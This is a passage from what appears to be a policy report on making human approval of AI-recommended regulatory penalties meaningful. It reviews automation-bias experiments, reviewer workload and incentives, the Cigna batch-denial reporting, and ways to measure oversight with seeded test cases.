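Judging first is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the user think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps on 199 people recruited online. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or press a button.

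When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its explanation found the right ingredient 8% of the time. The forcing steps raised this to 27%, compared with 49% for people with no AI. The steps therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. All three worked about equally well.

Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). The published averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain when the AI was wrong. Participants also tended to dislike the designs that protected them best. One commentator in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM) suggests that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate such steps better than consumers.

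Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The review *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing designs have sometimes made automation bias worse, and that physicians may stop paying attention to a system that interrupts them too often ("alert fatigue").

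*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the type of question matters. Its 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that an AI had produced for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted fewer faulty drafts than the group that considered changed steps, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. In one analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with no questions. The questions did not noticeably increase mental effort.

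"What did the system assume?" is still a good question to ask about the factory, because the system assumed that the factory's facility number had never changed. But Ghosh and colleagues' results give little reason to expect reviewers to think of that answer unprompted. A checklist could include a question about changed numbers, but like the worksheet in the Computer Sciences case, it would cover only the questions its designers had foreseen.

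### Explanations and original records

An explanation is useful if it makes a wrong recommendation easier to detect. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation was about as hard as doing the task. In its five studies, with 731 participants, explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking was easier, according to *AI Watchdog*.

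*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested people on tasks where suggestions are easy to check. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, where anyone can check a suggested path by adding up its distances. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations, meant to make people work out the rest, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more.

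The part of a penalty explanation that most needs checking can be the hardest to check. The factory's reviewer could confirm the multiplication in seconds, but confirming the count may take hours.

Language models add another difficulty because they can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions with answers from a supposed AI system, half of them wrong. Adding an explanation written by ChatGPT raised agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Adding only links to sources lowered it to 68.2%, and adding both resulted in 76.9%. On wrong answers, the links increased the average time per question from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes.

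Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the answer they were shown was wrong, participants got the question right 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% if they did not. Some of that difference may be because more careful people open more links. Participants also agreed less often with wrong explanations that contradicted themselves (70%) than with consistent ones (83%). One contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that put the share at about half.

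Reviewers may use evidence more when it is in the same window than when it is a link to another site. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people could open the underlying documents while they decided whether to accept an AI's verdict on a factual claim. They named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less often when the screen also offered a written explanation.

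The most detailed comparison is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). People judged whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate, either alone or with one of nine displays from a separate fact-checking AI. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checking AI was least confident, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Showing search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised this to 73.3%. No other display produced a significant improvement.

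Showing people only the evidence raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's verdict, which they had not seen, was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than they were alone when it was wrong.

In a later round, when people were more practised, the evidence no longer helped them with the hard sentences. They scored 82.7% on the full set without help, up from 75.1%. They now did worse with the display of the AI's verdict and confidence than with no help. An agency that tests a screen on new staff would therefore need to test it again once they have experience.

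### Displayed confidence

A confidence score could direct the reviewer's attention to doubtful cases if it matches how often the system is right. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%.

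With the accurate score, the AI's advice improved people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. With the inflated score, the gain fell to 7.2 points, and the rate at which people wrongly relied on the AI rose from 28% to 41%. Only 26% of the people shown the inflated score realised that the AI was overconfident. When the score was too low, the gain fell to 6.5 points because people ignored good advice.

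In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters now recognised the fault, but participants did no better overall because they trusted the AI's predictions less and rejected more of its good advice.

Language models may be especially unreliable when they express confidence as a number. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to choose a number, compared with 14% when it used words. An agency that wants to show reviewers a confidence level should base it on past results, such as how often checked recommendations of the same type were right.

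Even a score that accurately reflected the system's confidence could mislead the reviewer in the factory case. The system had no information suggesting that its count might be wrong, and a high score would discourage the reviewer from searching the records.

### A second opinion or an opposing case

An agency could also have another AI or a colleague argue against the penalty. Jain and colleagues tried this by showing people two AI arguments side by side, one that the sentence they were checking was accurate and one that it was not. The arguments didn't help when the AI was right or hurt when it was wrong, perhaps because people ignored them. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested a similar display with arguments from ChatGPT. Jain and colleagues cite it as evidence that opposing explanations make people rely less on wrong advice but also reject more correct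 advice.

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024), which reports three experiments, found the same trade-off when participants always saw a second opinion, whether from a person or another AI. When participants could choose whether to ask a peer, they sometimes avoided the loss. Showing a model's own second choice is a weaker substitute for a second opinion. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's top two answers to hard questions did better when the model was right, but not meaningfully better when it was wrong.

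Reviewers can also lose the benefit of judging first if the AI then argues for its own answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some participants made a choice, then saw the AI explain why its own choice was better. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw a one-sided explanation without choosing first. So after the factory's reviewer enters a count of 11, the screen should show where it differs from the AI's count of 14 and let the reviewer reopen the records, without presenting a case for 14.

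A second AI would probably not have helped the factory, since it would have found the same gap under the same facility number. It could be more useful in a dispute over how much credit to give for cooperation. The company is best placed to challenge the count because it has its own copies of the reports.

### The cost when the AI is usually right

In many of these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than the 5% assumed for the illustrative agency. The table applies their results to the 5% error rate. For forcing, it uses the implied accuracy figures for cases where the AI was right.

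| Change in design | Accuracy when AI is right | Accuracy when AI is wrong | Overall change if 5% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first, instead of seeing advice at once (*Who Goes First?*) | 96% to 94% | 62% to 66% | −1.7 points |
| Forcing step, instead of immediate explanation (Buçinca and colleagues) | 72% to 67% | 8% to 27% | −3.8 points |
| Links to sources, instead of explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 78% to 73% | 17% to 32% | −3.8 points |

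All three designs improve the catch rate, but all three would lower overall accuracy at this error rate, which is a serious objection to adding any of them to a penalty screen by itself. However, the participants mostly had to choose between their own answer and the AI's on limited evidence. A penalty reviewer who disagrees with the system about whether a report arrived can settle it by checking the register again. A good screen should make that easy, so that the reviewer responds to a disagreement by checking again rather than insisting on their first answer.

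### Two screens for the factory's case

The first screen shows only the AI's summary, above a button marked "Approve". According to the summary, the company failed to file 14 monthly emissions reports, a search under its facility number found no filings for those months, and the penalty is 14 × $10,000 = $140,000. The search result is genuine, the multiplication is correct and the summary is consistent, so the reviewer can't see the error on this screen. To find it, they would have to leave the screen and check whether the facility number had changed.

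The second screen uses the same case, with an illustrative total of 24 reports due over two years:

1. It lists all 24 reports, including the 14 that the system counts as missing, without marking which ones those are. It shows no recommended count or amount. Nothing looks wrong yet.
2. Each row links to the full register of the company's filings, which the reviewer can search by company name. When the reviewer opens the row for March, the register shows a report that arrived in April under an old facility number. The error becomes visible here, before the reviewer knows what the system recommended.
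3. The reviewer marks each report as filed, missing or undetermined. This gives 11 missing reports and an amount of $110,000.
4. The screen reveals the system's 14 reports and $140,000 and highlights the three rows that differ. The reviewer reopens those records, confirms that the reports arrived and changes the penalty.

The last step also gives careless reviewers another chance to catch their mistakes. A reviewer who found only two of the three reports would see two highlighted rows that share an old number, which is a good reason to look for more. One who marked a missing report as filed would see that mistake highlighted too.

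The second step works only if the link opens the whole register. If the link repeated the system's search, the reviewer would see 14 empty results, which would make the wrong count look better supported.

At five minutes each, checking 24 reports takes two hours. If this check raised the cost of a review from $1,000 to $1,200 without catching more errors, the illustrative break-even penalty would rise from $95,000 to about $114,000. If the check also raised the catch rate from 40% to 50%, with no more false overrides, the break-even penalty would fall to about $77,000.

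### A model approval form

The form below follows the second screen. The reviewer completes the first four fields before seeing the AI's recommendation. The software then locks those fields so that nobody can change an answer to match the recommendation.

| Field | Entry in the factory's case | Why the form asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Records searched | Filing register, by company name and both facility numbers | *Morgan v. United States* (1936) requires the official to consider the evidence, at least where the law requires a hearing. |
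| 2. Company's account | No written reply; the manager confirmed by telephone that the number had changed | The Dutch authority's test under Article 22 includes anything the affected person can add. |
| 3. Reviewer's own finding | 11 missing, 13 filed, none undetermined | People rarely admit doubt once they have seen AI advice, as *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* found. |
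| 4. Reviewer's own amount | 11 × $10,000 = $110,000, no adjustments | Judging first reduced agreement with the AI's flags in *Who Goes First?* |
| 5. AI's recommendation and version | 14 missing, $140,000, with the time the system produced it | New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation tells agencies to document the AI's role in a decision. |
| 6. Assumption behind any difference | The system assumed that the facility number had not changed | Questions about assumptions worked better than "what if" questions for Ghosh and colleagues, though not clearly better than none. |
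| 7. Final decision and reasons | Changed to $110,000; three reports arrived under the old number | Section 23 of New Zealand's Official Information Act lets people ask how an agency reached a decision that affects them. |
| 8. Name, time and secure signature | The reviewer's name and the time of signing | Section 6751(b) requires personal written approval, and auditors found that IRS supervisors had backdated some. |

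The company's reply, in the second field, can reveal the proposed penalty before the reviewer chooses an amount in the fourth. A company that has received a notice proposing $140,000 will probably mention that figure. The agency can black out the sum, or send the company the list of missing reports before proposing a penalty.

The reviewer gives reasons in the seventh field, even when agreeing with the system. If reasons were required only for overrides, approving the recommendation would be the quickest way to finish the form.

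## The reviewer's time, authority and responsibility

A reviewer with ten minutes can still fill in every field of the approval form. They can write that they searched the register after glancing at one page, and the form will look the same as one completed carefully. Whether officials check a penalty carefully depends on how many files are waiting, what happens to them if they refuse one, and whether they could still calculate one without the AI.

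### Ten hours or three

The illustrative agency's 1,000 reviews take 10,000 hours a year. After leave, training and meetings, an official might have 1,500 hours a year for files, so the agency needs about seven reviewers. If it employs only two, they have 3,000 hours, and each file gets three hours instead of ten.

Checking the factory's 24 reports against the register takes two of those three hours. That leaves one hour to telephone the manager, read any reply, consider mitigating factors and write reasons. The reviewer will have to skip something, and the register check is a likely choice because the form looks complete without it.

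A three-hour review, which costs $300 at $100 an hour, can still be worth doing. For a $100,000 penalty, it pays for itself if reviewers catch at least 25% of wrong recommendations, compared with 39% for a ten-hour review. Suppose a short review catches 30% and a long one 40%, with the same 1% rate of false overrides. The short review is then better for a $100,000 penalty, gaining $250 on average compared with $50, but the long one is better for a $1 million penalty, gaining $9,500 compared with $5,200.

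An agency with two reviewers could therefore spend ten hours on each of the largest penalties and less on the others. It could also raise the threshold until only about 300 files a year need review, which two people can handle at ten hours per file. Keeping the rule unchanged and letting the hours per file shrink would be worse, because the agency would be promising a review that its staff don't have time to do.

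Under the rule, a penalty can't take effect without approval, so a shortage of reviewers at first only delays penalties. But managers can see a backlog much more easily than a careless approval, and the quickest way to clear a backlog is to sign faster.

### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

A well-documented case of very fast sign-offs comes from health insurance. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

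Cigna's software, PXDX, compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of conditions for which the company would pay for the test or treatment. When the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor to deny. Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. In one case, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. The doctor who signed the denial letter had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

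The break-even formula helps explain why a company would do this. Processing a denial could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to examine them. PXDX removed the examination, which made small claims cheap to refuse. Appeals would not have corrected many mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. A regulator is similarly tempted if a rule requires only a signature, because a real review costs $1,000 and a signature alone costs almost nothing.

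Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna said that PXDX applied to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, only matched codes and used no AI. Patients had already received their treatment, and their doctors could resubmit a claim with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna also said that its medical directors reviewed the claims that didn't match and had no incentive to deny them.

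According to the same statement, Cigna automatically paid 94% of the claims that went through PXDX. That matters to whether the system was fair overall, but the dispute is about how carefully doctors examined the other 6%, and Cigna didn't say how long they spent. HealthLeaders reported that two members sued, alleging that PXDX let Cigna bypass the individual physician review that the law required.

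### Who can refuse, and what it costs them

Every month, Cigna's medical directors received a scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared. The company also had time targets for more complicated decisions. Its dashboards in early 2022 allowed four minutes for deciding whether to authorise treatment in advance, according to a report republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Someone who received messages from the medical directors said they had protested that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

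A target for closed files does the most harm when refusing a penalty takes longer than approving it. Suppose approval takes 10 hours and refusal takes 14, because the reviewer also has to write a memo and meet the enforcement team. At the illustrative rates, a reviewer with a target of 150 files a year would override four or five and end the year about 18 hours behind. That isn't much, but the reviewer can avoid it completely by approving everything.

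Agencies sometimes deliberately make it harder for staff to disagree with an algorithm. In Allegheny County, call screeners needed a supervisor's permission to go against the highest risk scores but not to follow them. A penalty agency could require the same paperwork for approving and refusing a penalty, and pause the deadline while a reviewer waits for the company's records. It should also keep penalty income out of reviewers' and managers' performance targets, since every refusal would otherwise count against them. The Polish job counsellors had formal authority to change a profile, but that authority did little to help those who feared trouble with their supervisors.

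A refusal should also stand unless the enforcement officer has new evidence or wins a formal appeal. At the IRS it may not stand, because lawyers can still seek a penalty that a supervisor has refused. If an officer can take a wrong penalty to three reviewers in turn, and each has an independent 40% chance of refusing it, the chance that at least one signs is about 94%, compared with 60% for a single reviewer.

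### Independence from the team behind the tool

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* treats organisations as one of three influences on automation bias, along with users and technical design. An organisation can affect its reviewers by having them report to the manager who bought the AI system. That manager has told colleagues that the system is accurate and worth its price. Each override is evidence against that, so a reviewer who wants a promotion has a reason to find fewer errors.

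Van Terheyden's appeal shows how an outside reviewer can change the result. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was how his own doctor had found the deficiency. He then went to an independent reviewer, who decided that the test was medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. One appeal is weak evidence, and the outside doctor also had his medical record, which may have mattered more than independence.

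The case for independent reviewers rests mostly on incentives, but independence can distance them from the people who built the system and know its weaknesses best. Those people may know, for example, that it matches reports only by current facility number, which the reviewer of the factory's case needs to know. Reviewers should therefore be able to question the technical team and receive its list of known faults, but someone outside that team should set their pay and assess their work. A small agency might have to borrow a reviewer from another department.

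### Does holding people responsible make them check?

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran another flight simulation to test whether accountability reduces automation errors. According to the summary in *Check the box!* (2023), people make fewer of these errors when they are accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. That suggests an agency should hold reviewers accountable for accuracy rather than speed.

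In a study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

*Check the box!* reports an experiment with 93 people, mostly students, who used an AI dashboard to choose the five best of ten job applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details. Some participants read that European privacy law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. They felt more responsible than the others but did not check more. Another group read that similar systems had made errors and that they should verify the ratings, and this group checked more. People who checked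 more tended to choose better applicants.

Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking* (2026), ran six experiments with 1,370 people on office tasks such as refunds and appointments. In one, participants reviewed AI-written posts for a clothing shop, two of which contained false statements about the shop's opening hours or free shipping. Some had to check the posts thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, while others only had to do a basic check. The less accountable people felt, the more complacent they said they were about checking, and complacent people accepted more of the false posts.

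This evidence is indirect because the analysis seems to compare how accountable people felt, not which instructions they received. It therefore can't establish that a manager's scrutiny made anyone catch more errors. But in the refund experiment, feeling unaccountable was most strongly linked to complacency when the task was complicated and people believed they had other urgent work, which is much like the position of a reviewer with three hours for a difficult file.

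Le and Kunz also found that complacency was less closely linked to trusting wrong AI output among people who expected their employer to judge them by results than among people who expected it to judge them by whether they followed procedure. An agency that checks only whether reviewers completed the form is judging them by procedure. To judge them by results, it would have to re-examine some approved files itself, because a company may pay a wrong penalty without complaint.

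Whom the reviewer answers to also matters. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest that accountable managers may expect their audience to value an algorithm's advice for its objectivity. This is a hypothesis, but it is plausible for regulators. A reviewer whose director trusts the system can point to the recommendation to defend a wrong approval, but not a wrong refusal.

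### When the reviewer takes the blame for the system

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over it. Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the driver.

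One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level. Operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that they acted on wrong information and that managers had ignored problems with the plant's filters.

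The reviewer who sees only the AI's summary of the factory's case is in a similar position, because the summary doesn't show the error. If the mistake becomes public, the agency can name the official who approved the $140,000 penalty. Ben Green makes a closely related criticism of oversight rules.

Elish does not claim that this always happens. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, and the manufacturer received most of the blame. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months looking for the cause. Elish is writing about public blame in the United States, not legal liability.

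The experiments and Elish's argument are compatible. Participants in the flight simulations could check accurate gauges, so making them answer for their decisions gave them a reason to look. An official who can't see the register can't check it, even with the same reason to look. The fair arrangement is to hold people responsible for what they control. The reviewer of the factory's case would answer for whether they searched the records, the manager of the AI system for how it matches facility numbers, and the head of the agency for employing two reviewers when the work needed seven. Naming all three before the system goes into use would make it harder to blame the reviewer for everything afterwards.

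Some financial regulators now put more weight on the third kind of responsibility. In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

The argument is partly about speed. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the June speech *Agents of change* that the length of software tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every four months by 2024, compared with every seven months in 2019. According to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, Breeden said relying on a human for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic". Members of an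 advisory group had raised the same doubt in February, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

The regulators were discussing AI agents in finance, which can act far more often than any person could check. The illustrative agency makes about four recommendations above $100,000 per working day, so someone can read each one. The regulators' argument applies better to its 5,000 small penalties, where one official could answer for a whole batch. For the large ones, an agency needs someone responsible for each case as well as someone responsible for the whole system. A director accountable for the system has good reason to staff it properly, but will not personally find three reports under an old facility number.

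### Training, and skills that fade

Training seems to work best when it covers the ways a system fails. Skitka found that students who learned about automation errors followed fewer wrong instructions, but adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference. *Check the box!* describes other experiments in which people saw a support system make mistakes during practice and relied on it less afterwards. People who rely on a system less may also reject its good advice. An agency could train reviewers on its own past errors, such as a changed facility number, so that they learn what to look for instead of becoming suspicious of everything.

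New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation goes further and wants reviewers to be able to explain and defend a decision independently of the AI's suggestion. Reviewers can do that only if they know how to work out a penalty, and they may lose that skill if the system always does it for them.

Elish cites research showing that pilots' skills fade when automation takes over, which is a warning for reviewers who rely on AI. Elish also cites the suggestion that lost skill was a major reason the pilots of Air France Flight 447 failed to recover from a stall in 2009. The plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses. The comparison is limited, because flying a plane by hand in an emergency is very different from counting reports.

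A researcher writing in Tech Policy Press reports that people relied more and more on AI systems that gave them direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. If penalty reviewers respond the same way, the share of errors they catch could fall over several years even if the agency's staff, hours and software stay the same. A separate problem is that new recruits may never have calculated a penalty without the system.

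One remedy is to have reviewers decide some cases from the original records, without the AI's summary or draft. Suppose each of the seven reviewers did this for one file in ten, which is about 14 files a year each and 100 in total. If each of these files took 20 hours instead of ten, they would add 1,000 hours of work a year, or two-thirds of another reviewer's time, at a cost of $100,000.

The company shouldn't bear the risk that an unaided official makes a mistake, so the reviewer could compare the decision with the AI's recommendation afterwards, as on the second screen in the factory's case. Unlike in that case, the reviewer would also have to find the relevant records and work out which reports were due. Fourteen files a year is a guess at how many are enough to maintain the skill, and an agency could start new staff with more.

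### A second reviewer

Two people who check a file independently should catch more errors than one. If each has a 40% chance of catching a wrong recommendation, at least one will catch it 64% of the time. But each also has a 1% chance of wrongly overriding a sound recommendation, so if either can override, the false-override rate rises to about 2%. With the illustrative figures, a second $1,000 review is worth its cost only for penalties above about $385,000.

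That is the best case, and agencies may not achieve it. In Skitka's experiment, pairs did no better than people working alone, even though both members had instructions to monitor the system. The second person also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which represented a co-pilot's other duties, so the pairs did not have twice the attention of one person. Similarly, a senior official who signs penalties between meetings does not add a second person's full attention.

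People may also make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In an experiment Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. In Le and Kunz's appointment experiment, complacent people were less willing to check the AI's output when their work was closely tied to a team's, but not when they worked independently. A second official who sees the first official's signature may likewise assume the first has already checked.

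If the second official only reads the first one's form, the catch rate could stay at 40%, or even fall if the first official becomes less careful, while the cost doubles. An agency that wants two reviews of its largest penalties should give the second official the original file without the first one's finding or name. If the two disagree, they should go back to the records together before either sees the AI's recommendation. The agency should choose files for a second review at random from the penalties above $385,000, so that the first official doesn't know in advance which ones will get it.

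## How to test whether approval changes anything

An agency can employ seven reviewers, give them ten hours per file and full authority to refuse, and still let most of the wrong penalties through, which it will only discover by measuring. Ben Green complained in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that policies reject rubber-stamping but give no standard for deciding whether a particular form of oversight is meaningful. A presentation published by the Council of Europe suggests treating oversight as effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". For penalties, that means getting more decisions right than the AI system would have alone.

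### Why the override rate settles so little

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, *r*, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. It mixes the wrong recommendations they correct with the sound ones they spoil:

*r* = *e·d* + (1 − *e*)*·f*

For the illustrative agency, the override rate is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0295, or 2.95%. A reviewer who never opened a file and rejected 3% of them at random would have almost the same rate, but would reject only one or two of the year's 50 wrong recommendations, along with 28 or 29 sound ones. When *e* is 5%, an override rate of 2.95% is compatible with any catch rate from zero to 59%.

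The table gives more illustrative examples, in pairs with similar override rates. The last two columns count wrong outcomes per 1,000 recommendations.

| Reviewers | *e* | *d* | *f* | Override rate | Wrong without review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The illustrative agency's | 5% | 40% | 1% | 2.95% | 50 | 40 |
| Reject files at random | 5% | 3% | 3% | 3.0% | 50 | 77 |
| Careful, with a poor AI system | 30% | 80% | 5% | 27.5% | 300 | 95 |
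| Distrustful, with a better system | 5% | 50% | 26% | 27.2% | 50 | 272 |
| Careful, with an excellent system | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10 | 2 |
| Inattentive, with a worse system | 5% | 20% | 0% | 1.0% | 50 | 40 |

A high rate can therefore come from careful reviewers or distrustful ones, and a low rate is as ambiguous as it was for the Polish job counsellors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends also reading individual cases.

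An override rate of exactly zero is more informative. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That conclusion is fair only after the reviewer has handled enough files. A reviewer whose true override rate is 2.95% has a 55% chance of overriding nothing in 20 files, but only about a 1% chance in 143 files, one reviewer's share of the year's work.

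The British data protection regulator wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

### Seeded cases

To measure the catch rate, someone has to know which recommendations are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant the errors. A seeded case is a test file with a known error, placed among real files. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends regular use of such tests, which it calls "anomaly injections", wherever they would not affect individuals or make operators perform worse.

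*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgement in science, describes steps that would also work for penalties: establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy, and introducing one known error. An auditor could start with a closed case in which the agency and the company agreed that 11 reports were missing. The auditor would replace the company's name with an invented one, move three of the reports it had filed to an old facility number, and have the AI system make its recommendation from the altered records. If the system counts 14 missing reports, the auditor knows that the three extra ones were filed.

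The hard part is making everything outside the file consistent with it. A good reviewer will search the register and telephone the factory, so the register has to contain the three reports and someone has to answer as the factory's manager. Otherwise the test would penalise the reviewers who check most thoroughly.

The test file must also never reach a real company. A hidden tag can stop the software from sending a notice or demanding payment, even after the reviewer signs. The file should list the auditor's contact details in case the tag fails. Once the reviewer signs, the software should reveal the test and remove the file from the penalty statistics and from any data used to train the system.

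Auditors should decide in advance what counts as catching the error in a test file. A reviewer who cuts a $140,000 penalty to $120,000 for good cooperation has overridden the recommendation but missed the error. Some test files should contain no error, so that auditors can see whether reviewers introduce mistakes of their own. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) rightly counts such mistakes among the risks that oversight has to reduce.

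Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 30 seeded errors. The measured catch rate is 40%, but 30 cases leave plenty of room for luck. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the share caught, *m* is the number of seeded errors and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[*p* + *z*²/2*m* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m* + *z*²/4*m*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*m*)

With these numbers, the interval is (0.464 ± 0.187) / 1.128, or about 25% to 58%. If *e*, *f* and the cost of review stay the same, the break-even penalty is about $333,000 at the bottom of that range and $51,000 at the top. Thirty cases are therefore too few to show whether $100,000 is a sensible threshold, but enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing.

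Thirty files also take 300 hours, a fifth of one reviewer's year. Pooling the results of all seven reviewers is more practical. If together they caught 40 of 100 seeded errors, the interval for their catch rate would be 31% to 50%, and the test would cost $100,000 in reviewers' time. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 370 cases.

*Known Good, Known Bad* also recommends comparing how reviewers perform under ordinary conditions with how they perform when explicitly told to audit. If reviewers catch 40% of seeded errors normally and 80% when told that a file may contain one, they know how to find errors but aren't looking hard enough. If they catch about 40% either way, the agency should look at their training and at which records they can see.

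### What airports learned from false threat images

Many airports test their baggage screeners in much the same way. Software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image.

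Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many fakes it takes to distinguish good screeners from weak ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. In the earlier years, about 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, call for at least 0.8. Reaching that level took 214 fakes on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481.

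These numbers would differ for penalty files, but a reviewer who handles 143 real files a year could never also complete 200 seeded ones. An agency should therefore use seeded cases to judge its review process, not to rank or discipline its reviewers.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had about one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes. A seeded catch rate may likewise overstate how often reviewers catch real errors, especially if the auditor plants obvious ones.

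Realism is a known weakness. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag. Screeners might then learn to look for bad editing instead of weapons. Similarly, reviewers could recognize a test company if it had no history before last month or no trace on the internet. Reviewers also talk to each other, so the auditor should use each case only for a short time.

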